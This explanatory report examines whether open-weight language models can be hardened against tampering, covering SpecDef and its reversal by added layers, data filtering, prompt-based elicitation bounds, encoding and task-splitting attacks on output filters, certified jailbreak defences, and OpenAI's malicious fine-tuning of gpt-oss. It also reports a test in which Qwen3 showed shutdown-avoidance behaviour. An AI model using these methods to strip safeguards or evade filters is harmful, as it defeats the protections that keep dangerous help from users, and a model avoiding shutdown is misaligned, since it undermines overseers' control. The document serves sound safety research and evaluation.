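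*Immunization* also has useful names for two kinds of guarantee. Let f(θ_t) be the model's harmfulness after t steps of harmful training, and φ the highest level the developer will accept. Strong resistance means that

f(θ_t) ≤ φ for every t

Weak resistance means that a model withstands an attack for up to some number of training steps, which the developer tries to push beyond the attacker's budget. The retraining argument rules out strong resistance against an attacker with unlimited resources, because that attacker could do a full training run. It does not rule out weak resistance.

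It also doesn't explain why tampering takes so little computing in practice. Fine-tuning a Deep Ignorance model on the missing biology took less than a thousandth of the computing time needed to train one. A defence could take hundreds of times more computing to undo without reaching the ceiling.

The main objection to the retraining argument is that it proves little about the release itself. Someone who trains from scratch gets no help from the released model, so the release has not made that person more dangerous. A developer could still aim for weights that give an attacker no head start over someone who never downloaded them. The argument does not rule this out, but the standard is very hard to meet because any capable model already has the language and reasoning skills that harmful training would build on. The argument's second premise can also fail, because computing power cannot supply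 facts that nobody has written down.

How much protection is enough then depends on who might attack, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers can't control outsiders' resources and goals. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) proposed training models to impede harmful fine-tuning. The method was meant only to increase the computing power, data and talent that misuse requires, as a supplement to access controls.

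### Why curvature limits the speed of fine-tuning

To guarantee any protection against a limited attacker, a developer needs to make fine-tuning provably slow. In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues, whose relearning tests appear in the previous section, developed one way to do this and then proved its limits.

Fine-tuning repeatedly moves the weights a small distance downhill on the loss. How far it can safely move each time depends on the curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes. Take a single weight w with the loss ½aw², which is lowest at w = 0. The slope is aw and the curvature is a. One step with learning rate η turns w into

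(1 − ηa) · w

If η is larger than 2/a, each step overshoots zero by so much that w ends up further away than before, and training diverges.

If a second weight has a curvature a million times smaller and shares the same learning rate, that rate still has to stay below 2/a. At that limit, the second weight needs about 350,000 steps to shrink by half. The sharpest curvature therefore limits how fast all the other weights can learn.

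A real model has a curvature for every pair of its weights. Researchers arrange these in a table called the Hessian. Any matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are the stretch factors. The largest singular value of the Hessian measures the sharpest curvature. For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, the best method that uses only slopes gets within ε of the lowest loss in about

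√(2c · ‖θ0 − θ*‖² / ε)

steps, where c is the limit on the curvature, θ0 is the starting weights and θ* the best ones. Raising the curvature 10,000-fold therefore raises this figure 100-fold. The formula describes the hardest losses of this kind, and real fine-tuning losses are not neat bowls, so it is only a guide to how the work grows.

A defender could also try to trap the attacker's training in a bad spot or start it far from any harmful solution. Rosati and colleagues dismiss the first option because bad spots are rare, hard to find and easy to escape by adding noise, and the second because a pre-trained model already lies close to good solutions for most tasks. This leaves curvature as the defender's remaining option.

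### Slowing an attacker with SpecDef

Rosati and colleagues prove that large singular values in a model's weight matrices can force the loss to have high curvature. Their method, SpecDef (spectral deformation), multiplies the largest singular values of a few layers by a huge factor and inserts a new layer beside each of those layers to cancel the effect.

A model with two weights shows why this works. Suppose its output is b · a · x, where x is the input and the weights a and b are both 1. Changing a to 1,000 and b to 1/1,000 leaves the output the same. But the curvature with respect to b is proportional to a², so it becomes a million times larger. An attacker must then use a learning rate about a million times smaller, at which other weights hardly change.

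Applying SpecDef to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b took under 15 seconds, and the modified models' scores on standard ability tests changed by about a point at most. Rosati and colleagues applied it to five layers of a Llama model that had unlearned biology, with a multiplier of 10,000. They then tried to restore the knowledge in 15 runs, three at each of five learning rates. In every run, the model's language ability collapsed before it had relearned anything. Three training methods designed to cope with sharp curvature also failed to get round the defence once the multiplier was large enough.

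Protecting refusals was harder. Only a multiplier of a million made every harmful fine-tuning run collapse at every learning rate. Small multipliers helped the attacker. At the lowest learning rate, a multiplier of 1,000 cut the average run from 293 steps to 33. The attacked models still became harmful, although at least one also lost much of its language ability.

SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning. This would stop a hospital from accidentally weakening its model's refusals, but only because the hospital couldn't train the model on its letters at all. *Immunization* warned that such defences would create social pressure to undo them, because many people want to adapt models for harmless purposes.

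### What Theorems 7 and 8 state

Theorem 7 applies to networks that alternate weight matrices with simple fixed functions, called activations. It assumes that the inputs have a maximum size, and that the activations and their first two derivatives do not magnify what passes through them. Under these assumptions, the only way to raise the curvature without limit while preserving the model's outputs is to change the weight matrices. This is because curvature comes from products of inputs, activation derivatives and weights, and the first two can contribute only a limited amount.

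Theorem 8 gives the price of undoing such a change. Let M be the largest singular value in any of the model's n weight matrices. By adding at most (k − 1) · n layers, an attacker can lower the largest singular value to

M^(1/k)

without changing the outputs. If the defender has raised M to 1,000,000, the attacker's options include these:

| k | Largest singular value afterwards | Added layers per original layer, at most |
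|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 3 | 100 | 2 |
| 6 | 10 | 5 |

The attacker has a large advantage. If the attacker can train without difficulty at a singular value of 100, the defender has to multiply M by 100 to make the attacker add one more layer for each original layer.

In their own tests, Rosati and colleagues first modified a single layer of the Llama model. Adding one layer was enough to restore relearning at a multiplier of 100,000, two at a million and three at a billion. They then modified every layer of a model with 360 million parameters. Undoing SpecDef made that model about four, six and ten times larger at multipliers of 100,000, a million and ten million. At ten million, however, the parameter count they give, 4.99 billion, is closer to six times the defended model's 876 million. At that multiplier, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 GB and each training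 step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

An ordinary gaming computer can handle that. Growing a 120-billion-parameter model by the same factor would take a cluster of processors, which would stop many individuals. Rosati and colleagues accept that such costs deter only attackers with little skill or money and would not stop a state seeking help with weapons.

### Which defences the theorems don't cover

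Rosati and colleagues write in their main text that any method that works by lengthening harmful training is open to this attack. The proofs support only the more careful version in their appendix. The theorems cover defences that slow all training by raising curvature, in networks that meet the assumptions. Theorem 8 also gives an upper limit on the effort an attacker needs. Rosati and colleagues think that attacks that take less effort are unlikely, but they have not proved it.

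Earlier defences such as TAR and RepNoise fall outside the theorems. Rosati and colleagues found that the weights of models hardened by these methods had about the same singular values as those of the undefended model. The methods seem to work by placing the model in a spot where the harmful loss is almost flat, so training has little slope to follow. The team tested seven hardened models that had not relearned the forbidden material in 510 steps at a low learning rate. But after a small change to the weights that left the outputs unchanged, six of them relearned it within 23 to 196 steps on average. The seventh, TAR, averaged 51% on the test, and at least one of its runs collapsed.

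The theorems also don't cover methods that slow only one kind of training. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) describes one such method, which aims to make a chosen harmful task hard to learn without affecting others. The paper's analysis covers a very simple case, in which the attacker trains one new layer on top of a linear model.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds that sharp curvature alone is not enough, because the loss on harmful tasks can still fall quickly if its slope near the released weights is steep. It proposes putting the model on a plateau, where this loss is nearly flat. An obvious test is whether a plateau can survive the change that defeated the earlier methods.

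### Does removing the knowledge avoid the problem?

Theorems 7 and 8 don't apply to data filtering, because it doesn't rely on raising curvature to slow the attacker's training. But a developer who wants to guarantee that relearning will be slow still needs a way to calculate how slow. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that measuring how much harmful information the model holds can't be enough by itself.

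They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another and is zero when the two are independent. The argument has four steps:

1. A developer or an attacker can write the same model in many ways, with different weights but identical outputs.
2. Rewriting a model is reversible, so it does not change the mutual information.
3. Rewriting does change how far each training step moves the model's behaviour.
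4. A guarantee calculated from mutual information alone therefore has to hold for the version that learns fastest.

Suppose a model's final layer multiplies a set of features by a weight matrix and adds a constant. If the matrix is zero, the output is the same for every input and carries no information about the right answer. But the earlier layers still compute the features, and in one constructed case, a single training step is enough to make use of them.

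They also tested two of the Deep Ignorance models, one trained on unfiltered data and one with the strong filter. They trained each for 293 steps on biology questions, with and without first rescaling some weights in a way that preserved the model's outputs.

| Model | Steps to reach 60% on the training questions (median) | Final score on training questions | Final score on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
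| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Strong filter | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling removed the filtered model's apparent resistance on the training questions, and it made the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one without removing any data. Rosati and colleagues go too far in their introduction when they call the original resistance results "simply artifacts" of how the weights were written. On new questions, which better test whether the model learned the subject, the rescaled filtered model was still 6 points behind, although with three runs per model that gap may be chance. The original attack also ran for 10,000 steps on biology papers. Later in the paper, the team limits the conclusion to these runs and this budget, which is easier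 to defend.

The theorem shows that a developer cannot infer how long relearning will take from how much information is missing, but it doesn't show that filtering fails. The team also notes that mutual information with one set of harmful documents doesn't capture what the model could work out from harmless ones.

### Behaviours that keep a small probability

The next argument is about prompts, so it needs no access to the weights. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a probability distribution over sentences. For a given behaviour, such as politeness, each sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They then describe the model as a mixture:

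P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the share of the ill-behaved one before anyone has typed anything. They make three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero, however small.
- P₋ stays ill-behaved after any prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ.
- The two components stay distinguishable. A sentence typical of P₋ is more likely under P₋ than under P₊, by a factor whose logarithm averages more than β.

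Their Theorem 1 states that some prompt will then bring the model's average score below γ + ε, for any ε the attacker chooses. The prompt needs no more than about

(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences. The reason is Bayes' rule. Each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies the odds that the text comes from P₋ by about e^β, and the model continues the text accordingly. Because the odds multiply, the length of the prompt grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

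Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments on Meta's Llama models that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. In the worst case for the attacker, the ill-behaved component makes up about one part in ten trillion of the model's distribution, and the formula still gives a prompt length of only about seven sentences with ε at 0.1. Making that component another million times rarer would add fewer than three sentences.

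Three further theorems cover common precautions. Standing instructions to behave well increase the amount of text an attacker needs, in proportion to the length of the instructions. An attacker also needs more text in a conversation than in a single prompt, because the model's well-behaved replies counteract the attack. If a service generates n answers and shows the best one, the prompt has to be log(n)/β sentences longer. For a thousand answers and a β of 5, that is less than a sentence and a half.

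Because the team could not isolate the ill-behaved component of a real model, they used a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat, fine-tuned to behave badly, as a stand-in. Prompts built as in the proof made the original model misbehave within a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicted, and standing instructions delayed this by about one sentence. The team also estimated that β was about five times larger for the safety-trained model than for the raw model. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

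The theorem applies only if the model has a whole component that stays harmful whatever anyone types. People often leave out this condition and summarise the result as "any behaviour with non-zero probability can be triggered", and the paper's abstract puts it in similar terms. A model might have a one-in-a-billion chance of giving one harmful answer without having such a component, and then the proof doesn't apply. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, so it doesn't show that the model will write a long and competent answer. And a prompt can't bring out knowledge that no component has, so the theorem is no argument against filtering.

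Wolf and colleagues say that limiting prompt length or controlling the model's internal activations while it answers could in theory get around their result. A hosted service can use both methods, but someone running a downloaded model can ignore them, leaving the context window as the only limit on prompt length.

### Judging outputs by their meaning

Many services also check a model's outputs with a filter. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) give three arguments that no filter can reliably block text based on its meaning.

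One argument that perfect security is impossible starts from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it behaves that way. Malicious behavior is one example, so no filter can correctly sort every program that a model might write into harmful and harmless.

Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply, because it concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. They point to virus detection as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice. The theorem also rules out only a filter that blocks every harmful program and no harmless ones. A filter can still block every program it can't verify, but it will also block a lot of harmless code.

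Their own theorem, Theorem 2, applies to texts of limited length. It has three premises:

1. The model can rewrite its output in any reversible code that the user specifies.
2. The user may know a code that the filter doesn't.
3. If a text is harmful, a coded version is just as harmful to give to someone who can decode it.

Suppose the filter allows some texts and blocks others. For any allowed text, some code turns a blocked text into exactly that one. The filter can't distinguish the innocent text from the disguised harmful one, so by the third premise it must block it. A consistent filter must therefore allow everything or nothing.

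The argument's weak point is its strict standard for the filter, which has to block a weather forecast that might be a coded recipe, even if the user asked about the weather. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the strict result doesn't hold for a filter that examines the request along with the answer, and that they did not consider filters that monitor the model's internals. Models also make mistakes when they follow complicated instructions, although giving them a program to do the encoding makes the first premise more realistic.

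Their remaining argument also applies to filters that don't judge meaning. A user can split a harmful task into harmless parts, ask for each in a separate conversation and assemble the answers. A malicious program, for example, may consist largely of functions with ordinary uses, and a filter that checks one conversation at a time has no basis for blocking any of them. In the extreme case, a filter that allows only two different outputs could still leak a forbidden text one bit at a time, so only a filter that allows a single output is completely safe.

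As Glukhov and colleagues point out, this requires a user who already knows how the parts fit together. A model does not reveal anything just by printing every letter of the alphabet, because arranging the letters takes knowledge the user lacks. How much the parts help has to be judged case by case.

An attacker who holds the weights doesn't need these tricks, because he can switch the filter off. But the splitting argument also matters for data filtering, because a model that never saw a dangerous procedure may still supply its ordinary-looking parts. For hosted systems, Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls, which limit what an untrusted user or document can reach without having to judge what a text means.

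### Proof and track record

The case against hardening is based much more on experience than on these theorems. In the relearning tests from February 2026, seven of the nine defences applied to a finished Llama model resisted relearning for all 510 steps at the lowest learning rate. At a rate ten times higher, all seven failed within 70 steps on average. A team that tested only the lowest rate could have honestly reported seven robust defences. Adaptive attacks on jailbreak and prompt-injection defences have produced much the same pattern.

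The nine defences have different mechanisms, but all of them start from a model that already has the knowledge and try to make it hard to reach. Their failures are strong evidence that a tenth defence of this type will probably fail too. They are weaker evidence about a defence built on a different principle, and they can't show that every possible defence will fail.

Ciphers have a similar history. Codebreakers defeated most of the ciphers that people relied on in earlier centuries, but no one had proved that every cipher could be broken, and in the 1940s Claude Shannon proved that one, the one-time pad, was unbreakable. The comparison offers developers only limited encouragement, because a cipher depends on its user keeping a key secret, and a developer who publishes weights in usable form keeps no such secret.

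The theorems, by contrast, are certain, but only for the cases they cover. Theorem 8 would hold even if no one had ever broken a real defence, but it does not apply to methods that leave curvature unchanged.

### What no result excludes

These arguments do not rule out four kinds of guarantee, but nobody has yet achieved any of them for a capable open-weight model against a determined attacker who has the weights.

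- **A guarantee against attackers with a stated budget.** The retraining argument only sets a ceiling on the cost of an attack. To prove a minimum, a developer would have to show that every attack within the budget is slow, for every equivalent way of writing the weights that the attacker could reach.
- **A model that lacks the knowledge, facing people who can't get the data.** This works only for knowledge that is scarce outside the model and that the model can't infer from what it has.
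- **A guarantee for a limited set of inputs.** Wolf and colleagues' formula shows how demanding this could be. If β is 5, a model that is safe against every prompt of up to 100 sentences needs an ill-behaved component with a share below about 10⁻²¹⁵, or a model that doesn't fit their assumptions. Proofs of this kind exist for much narrower sets of inputs.
- **Weights that the holder can run but not read or change.** Rosati and colleagues suggest that future work look at specialised hardware and encryption. These would remove the first premise of the retraining argument for the released copy, though not for a replacement that someone trains separately. They would also mean that the developer was no longer publishing an open-weight model in the usual sense.

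## What can hardening guarantee, and on what assumptions?

Every assurance about a language model is conditional on what people do. A mathematical certificate holds only while the person running the model runs the checking procedure described in the proof. Encrypted weights would stay protected only while nobody extracts them or the key. A claim that a safeguard is hard to remove holds only until somebody finds an easier way. Claims about difficulty are the weakest of these assurances, but they are the only ones that apply to a person who has an ordinary copy of the weights.

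### Certificates against added text

Suppose an attacker takes a harmful request that a safety filter would catch and adds a meaningless string that makes the filter miss it. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed a procedure called erase-and-check:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter again, then delete the last two, and so on up to d tokens.
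3. Treat the prompt as harmful if the filter flags any of these versions.

If the attacker added at most d tokens to the end, one of the versions is the original request. A filter that recognises the original will therefore catch the attacked prompt too, whatever the added tokens are. For harmful requests P from a collection H,

E_{P∈H} [ EC(P + α) ] ≥ E_{P∈H} [ F(P) ] for every α of at most d tokens

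Here α is the added text, F(P) is 1 if the filter flags P, and EC is 1 if the whole procedure flags its input. The certified detection rate is the filter's detection rate on unattacked requests, so measuring it doesn't require running an attack.

With Llama 2 as the filter, that rate was 92% on 520 harmful requests. A small classifier trained for the purpose caught all 120 of its test requests, but with so few tests its true miss rate could be about 2.5%. The test requests came from the same collection as the training requests and averaged only about 15 tokens. The certificate doesn't cover rewording or translation, because a reworded or translated request is a new P that the filter may not recognise.

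The procedure takes much longer when the attacker can scatter tokens through the prompt. If the added tokens form a single block, the number of versions to check grows roughly as the prompt's length times d. If they are scattered, the procedure has to try removing every subset of up to d tokens. With the small classifier on one data-centre processor, the average time per prompt was 0.32 seconds for two scattered tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six. Those prompts were very short. By simple counting, a 20-token prompt has about 60,000 versions with up to six tokens removed, a 40-token prompt has 4.6 million, and a 1,000-token hospital letter has more than a quadrillion.

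Erase-and-check also let through at least 97% of safe prompts when it defended against suffixes of up to 20 tokens. But the certificate covers only harmful prompts, so an attacker might add text that gets a harmless prompt blocked. Kumar and colleagues think such an attack makes little sense in practice, since users have no reason to sabotage their own prompts. That is less reassuring for a hospital, because outsiders write the letters and may have such a reason.

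### Certificates against changed text

Randomised smoothing also covers an attacker who replaces tokens. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs a detector on each, and judges the prompt by the share flagged as harmful. Replacing a few tokens affects only some of the copies, which limits how much that share can change.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, work this out for several kinds of random alteration. Suppose the defender hides each token with probability β and the attacker changes d tokens. In a share β^d of the copies, every changed token is hidden, so the attack has no effect there. If the detector flagged a share p of the copies before the attack, it still flags at least

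p − (1 − β^d)

With β at 0.1, this figure can't exceed 10% after one changed token, 1% after two and 0.01% after four. A majority vote would therefore certify nothing, so the team flags a prompt when roughly one copy in 22,000 looks harmful. They certified 2.02 changed tokens on average with a million copies per prompt, GPT-4o as the detector and a variant that replaces tokens at random instead of hiding them. They set the threshold using a set of ordinary prompts, and say this isn't an independent estimate of how many innocent prompts it would block.

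The result is small partly because a few words carry most of a request's meaning. If changing two words makes a request harmless, a detector certified against two changed words would have to flag the harmless version too. The team's own annotations put the limit on certification at 2.12 tokens on average, so 2.02 is close to the best possible. Counting changed tokens is a poor way to measure the distance between requests, because one new word can make a request harmless, while a full translation changes every word and leaves the request harmful. Chen and colleagues suggest that future certificates may need to measure distance by meaning.

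*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a median certificate of 8 changed tokens, with almost no loss on a knowledge test. The defense keeps a random 70% of the prompt's tokens in each of 100,000 copies and takes a majority vote. The certificate can't be right, because a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies, and an attack that flips all of those wins the vote.

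The error is in the statement of their theorem. Let p_A and p_B be the shares of copies voting for the leading verdict and the runner-up, and let ρ be the chance that a copy contains none of the changed tokens. The proof ends with the condition

p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ)

but the theorem requires only a margin above 1 − 2ρ. When copies keep 70% of the tokens, ρ is 0.3 for one changed token, so the proof requires a margin of 1.4, and no margin can exceed 1. At the team's sparsest setting, which keeps 10% of the tokens, the corrected condition allows at most about six changed tokens instead of the reported 28. That setting also cut the knowledge score from 68% to 34%. The measured drop in the success of one suffix attack, from 84.2% to 1.2%, doesn't depend on the theorem, but it is an ordinary test result and not a guarantee.

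Other certificates depend on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM alters random characters in N copies of a prompt and follows the majority. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the probability that it stops an attack as

Σ_{t=⌈N/2⌉}^{N} C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^{N−t}

where α now stands for the chance that the attack fails on one altered copy. With ten copies, the defence works about 95% of the time if α is 0.7, but only 37% of the time if α is 0.4. To calculate α, the proof assumes that an attack always fails once k or more of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because success rates decline gradually as more characters change. It substitutes a probability of failure estimated from two known types of attack. This is more realistic, but the resulting guarantee may not hold for an attack that someone designs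 to survive altered characters.

Attack tests can't guarantee that a defence is secure. Chen and colleagues' strongest white-box attack reduced the robustness of most defences without randomness to nearly 0%, while randomised defences appeared to resist more than 60% of 20-token suffixes. The team doesn't believe the 60% figure, since 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means. They think randomness mostly makes attacks harder to find, so there may be successful attacks that nobody has found.

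### Why a certificate doesn't come with the weights

All these certificates cover a model together with a procedure that someone runs around it. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents this as an advantage, because its method can protect any model, including closed ones, without access to the model's internals. A hospital also benefits, because it can run the procedure on every incoming letter, limit the letters' length, and keep outsiders from switching the procedure off.

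Someone with a copy of the weights can load them in an ordinary program and skip the certified procedure, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tune the model to cope with missing words, but their certificate comes from the vote, not the training. A developer who advertises a certified open-weight model should therefore say that the certificate holds only if the operator runs the certified procedure, and that it gives no protection against the operator.

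### Weights that people can run but not change

Some proposals would keep the weights secret from users even while the model runs on their own machines. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. According to *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026), this could protect weights in principle, but it is orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computing, and most experts consider it impractical for large generative models. The answer also normally comes out encrypted. Anyone who can decrypt it can usually decrypt the weights too, so the developer would have to keep the key and decrypt every answer.

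Trusted hardware would decrypt the weights only inside a sealed part of a processor. With a split model, the developer would keep some layers on its own server and publish the rest.

| Arrangement | What it would guarantee | Condition, and who must keep it | What users could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | The holder can't read the weights | The developer protects the key and decrypts the answers | Run the model on private data, very slowly |
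| Trusted hardware | The holder can't read or edit the weights | The chip maker's protections withstand an attacker who owns the machine | Run it at home, but not inspect or adapt it |
| Split model | The published part doesn't work alone | The developer keeps its layers secret and its server online, and nobody trains a good replacement | Inspect and fine-tune the published part |

With trusted hardware, one successful extraction anywhere would let the weights circulate as an ordinary open-weight model. With a split model, the developer has to choose how much to withhold, because a small missing part may be easy to replace and a large one effectively makes the model a hosted service. The hospital would also have to send the developer intermediate results calculated from its letters, which could defeat the purpose of running a model in-house.

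None of these arrangements would block attacks through the prompt. Hoscilowicz tested Alibaba's Qwen3-30B on 76 scenarios meant to elicit behaviour such as avoiding shutdown. The model showed such behaviour in 2.82% of responses when a short text at the end of the prompt forbade it, and in 81.69% when the text encouraged it. A protected model also wouldn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, because people couldn't freely study and modify it. Hoscilowicz concludes that withholding the weights is the only widely deployed way to let developers steer a model while restricting attackers.

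### How to state a cost claim

Ordinary open weights leave the developer with claims about cost. Suppose a model card says that "the safeguards are highly resistant to tampering". Nobody can show this to be false, because it doesn't specify an attack or a price. A testable claim has to cover at least five things:

- **Attack type.** In their October 2026 paper on certificates, Rosati and colleagues define a guarantee as a bound that holds for every attack in a stated family, so the fastest attack determines it. The claim should also include any preparation. In one of their experiments on a small model, rewriting the weights without changing the model's outputs cut the time needed to restore an unlearned ability from 280 steps to 25.
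- **Budget.** Steps alone are hard to compare, because a step can process one example or hundreds. The 10,000 steps in O'Brien and colleagues' test of filtering covered about 30,000 tokens each. Money, tokens and working time are better units, and they should include the failed runs.
- **Data.** An attack that uses public papers costs much less than one that needs an expert to write the training text.
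- **Ability retained.** The claim should say how much general ability the altered model may lose before the attack counts as a failure.
- **Who tested it.** Readers need to know whether the testers were independent and how much they knew about the defence.

With invented figures, the vague claim might become:

Four outside testers had the weights, the training code and a full description of the defence. They spent four weeks and $5,000 of computing trying to raise the model's score on an unpublished virology test from 25% to 60%. They could use any public text, fine-tune any of the weights, and rewrite the weights beforehand. None of their runs reached 60% without lowering the model's general-ability score by more than a tenth.

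Another team can repeat this test and may get a different result. If someone later succeeds for $300, removal costs at most $300, so no number of failed attacks can establish a minimum cost.

### One person pays, and everyone downloads

Attackers of a hosted model have to start again whenever its operator blocks a method, but removing an open model's safeguards is a one-time cost. If removal costs F, a finished copy costs c to download and run, and n people use it, the average cost per person is

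F/n + c

Even this average exaggerates what most users pay, because one of them pays F and the others pay only c.

Suppose removing a model's safeguards costs $20,000, running the modified copy costs $10, and 1,000 people want it. The average cost is $30 per person. If better hardening raises the cost of removal to $200,000, the average rises to $210, but 999 people still pay $10 each as long as someone does the work and publishes the result.

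Hardening can make that less likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 groups would pay $20,000 to remove the safeguards, and that each would independently have a 10% chance of sharing its copy. The probability that at least one copy gets out is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. If hardening raises the cost to $200,000 and only five groups would pay it, the probability falls to about 41%. The tenfold increase helps this much only because it excludes most of the groups that might have shared a copy. An increase from $20 to $200 might exclude almost nobody.

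Cost also matters in some cases where the basic argument doesn't apply:

- **Unshared copies.** A group planning an attack may keep its altered model secret, so the next group has to pay again. Some models also interest too few people for anyone to publish an altered version.
- **Specialised knowledge.** Someone who strips out refusals and shares the result helps people with many kinds of harmful request. Restoring missing knowledge of one biological technique helps only those who want that technique, and the person doing it may need data that few others have.
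- **Delay.** If removal takes a year instead of a day, defenders have that year to prepare.

### Accidents and attacks

In their February 2026 paper on slowing fine-tuning, Rosati and colleagues distinguish a "safety regime", in which nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, from a "security regime" with motivated attackers. Their method, SpecDef, protects against accidents, but a motivated attacker can undo it by adding layers to the model.

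The two regimes need different tests. To test for accidents, a developer should fine-tune the model as customers do, with ordinary data and settings, and report how often its refusals weaken. To test for attacks, the developer should look for the worst result that any choice of data and settings can produce. The developer should report the two results separately, as Hossain and colleagues do.

A guarantee against accidents is easier to rely on because the person who has to meet its condition wants the guarantee to hold. Rosati and colleagues also mention avoiding liability as a reason to harden models in the safety regime. Someone who adds layers to a model to undo SpecDef could hardly claim to have weakened the model by mistake.

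### Is tamper resistance worth pursuing against biological weapons?

Supporters of this research would accept an imperfect defence that would make safeguards too difficult or expensive to remove for most people who might misuse a model, and gain time for vaccines, disease surveillance and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Data filtering was a large improvement on earlier defences, and cheaper computing alone wouldn't reduce the cost of collecting the missing training text.

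Sceptics cite estimates that undoing the filter in a 7-billion-parameter model costs about $50 to $200, and note that computing keeps getting cheaper. A developer who wants this to cost at least $10,000 three years after release would need it to cost about $27,000 at release if better chips alone cut costs 1.4-fold a year. If better training methods raise that rate to 4.2-fold a year, it would need to cost about $740,000, thousands of times the current estimates.

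The cost of training a comparable model from scratch also falls, and that cost limits the value of any safeguard. At the faster rate, a model that costs $10 million to train today would cost about $32,000 in four years. AI agents that can do the engineering may also remove the need for expert skill. Every capable developer would have to adopt the safeguards, because an attacker can choose the least protected model.

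Sceptics also doubt that computing costs stop anyone. They argue that a group that can pay for a laboratory and its staff won't give up over $10,000 of fine-tuning, and that a group without those things is held back more by their absence than by a model's refusals. This is a strong argument against defences that only make training slower. It is weaker against filtering, because a group with a laboratory may still lack knowledge that computing power can't supply. It also assumes that models don't help much with laboratory work. If they do, safeguards could affect groups that currently fail for lack of skill.

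Much of the disagreement is about how the cost of removing safeguards grows with a model's size. The earlier protein-model experiments suggest that it grows, but a larger language model might relearn a subject from fewer examples or work out the missing facts from related ones. If cost grows faster than size, hardening the largest models could delay removal by years. If it grows more slowly, developers would need another improvement at least as large as the one filtering brought, and would have to find it before cheaper computing cancelled the gain. Present evidence best supports further work on filtering scarce knowledge out of large models. The case for making refusals harder to remove from small models is poor, because removing them is cheap and one person can do it for everybody.

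## When is it justified to publish the weights of a capable model?

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights can't rely on its refusals, because somebody will probably remove them and share the modified model. The developer therefore has to judge the model as if it had no safeguards, and consider how much it would add to what people can already get elsewhere.

### The test

Before publishing the weights, the developer has to remove the model's refusals, train it further on the dangerous subject as a capable attacker would, and test the result. Asking the finished model harmful questions isn't enough, because a model that refuses them all scores zero however much it knows. Filtering dangerous text out of the training data still counts in favour of publishing if the missing knowledge is hard to put back.

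Comparing the result with what is already available gives the marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what is already possible:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Nobody can directly measure the risk with or without a model's release, so developers compare models' scores on tests of dangerous abilities. Publishing a model that could help a novice make a weapon adds little risk if a stronger model is already free to download, but much more if it would be the first freely available model with that ability.

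The developer has to weigh the added harm against the benefits. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) lists several. People can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to their own work, and pay only for the computing. The provider can't change or withdraw it, and researchers can study its internals.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it on 5 August 2025, and described the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The team assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

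They called their method malicious fine-tuning and used the training system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They trained one version of the model only to stop refusing. It refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using a coding environment.

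They compared these versions with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They also used Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to see how much a browser might help an open model.

The closed model in the comparison was OpenAI's o3. For biology, the team used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most someone could extract from a hosted model by jailbreaking it or splitting up a request. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on dangerous abilities. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If gpt-oss did worse than o3 even after malicious fine-tuning, OpenAI could conclude that gpt-oss was below High too.

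The table shows how the fine-tuned model did on OpenAI's four biology tests.

| Test | What it asks for | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find written down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
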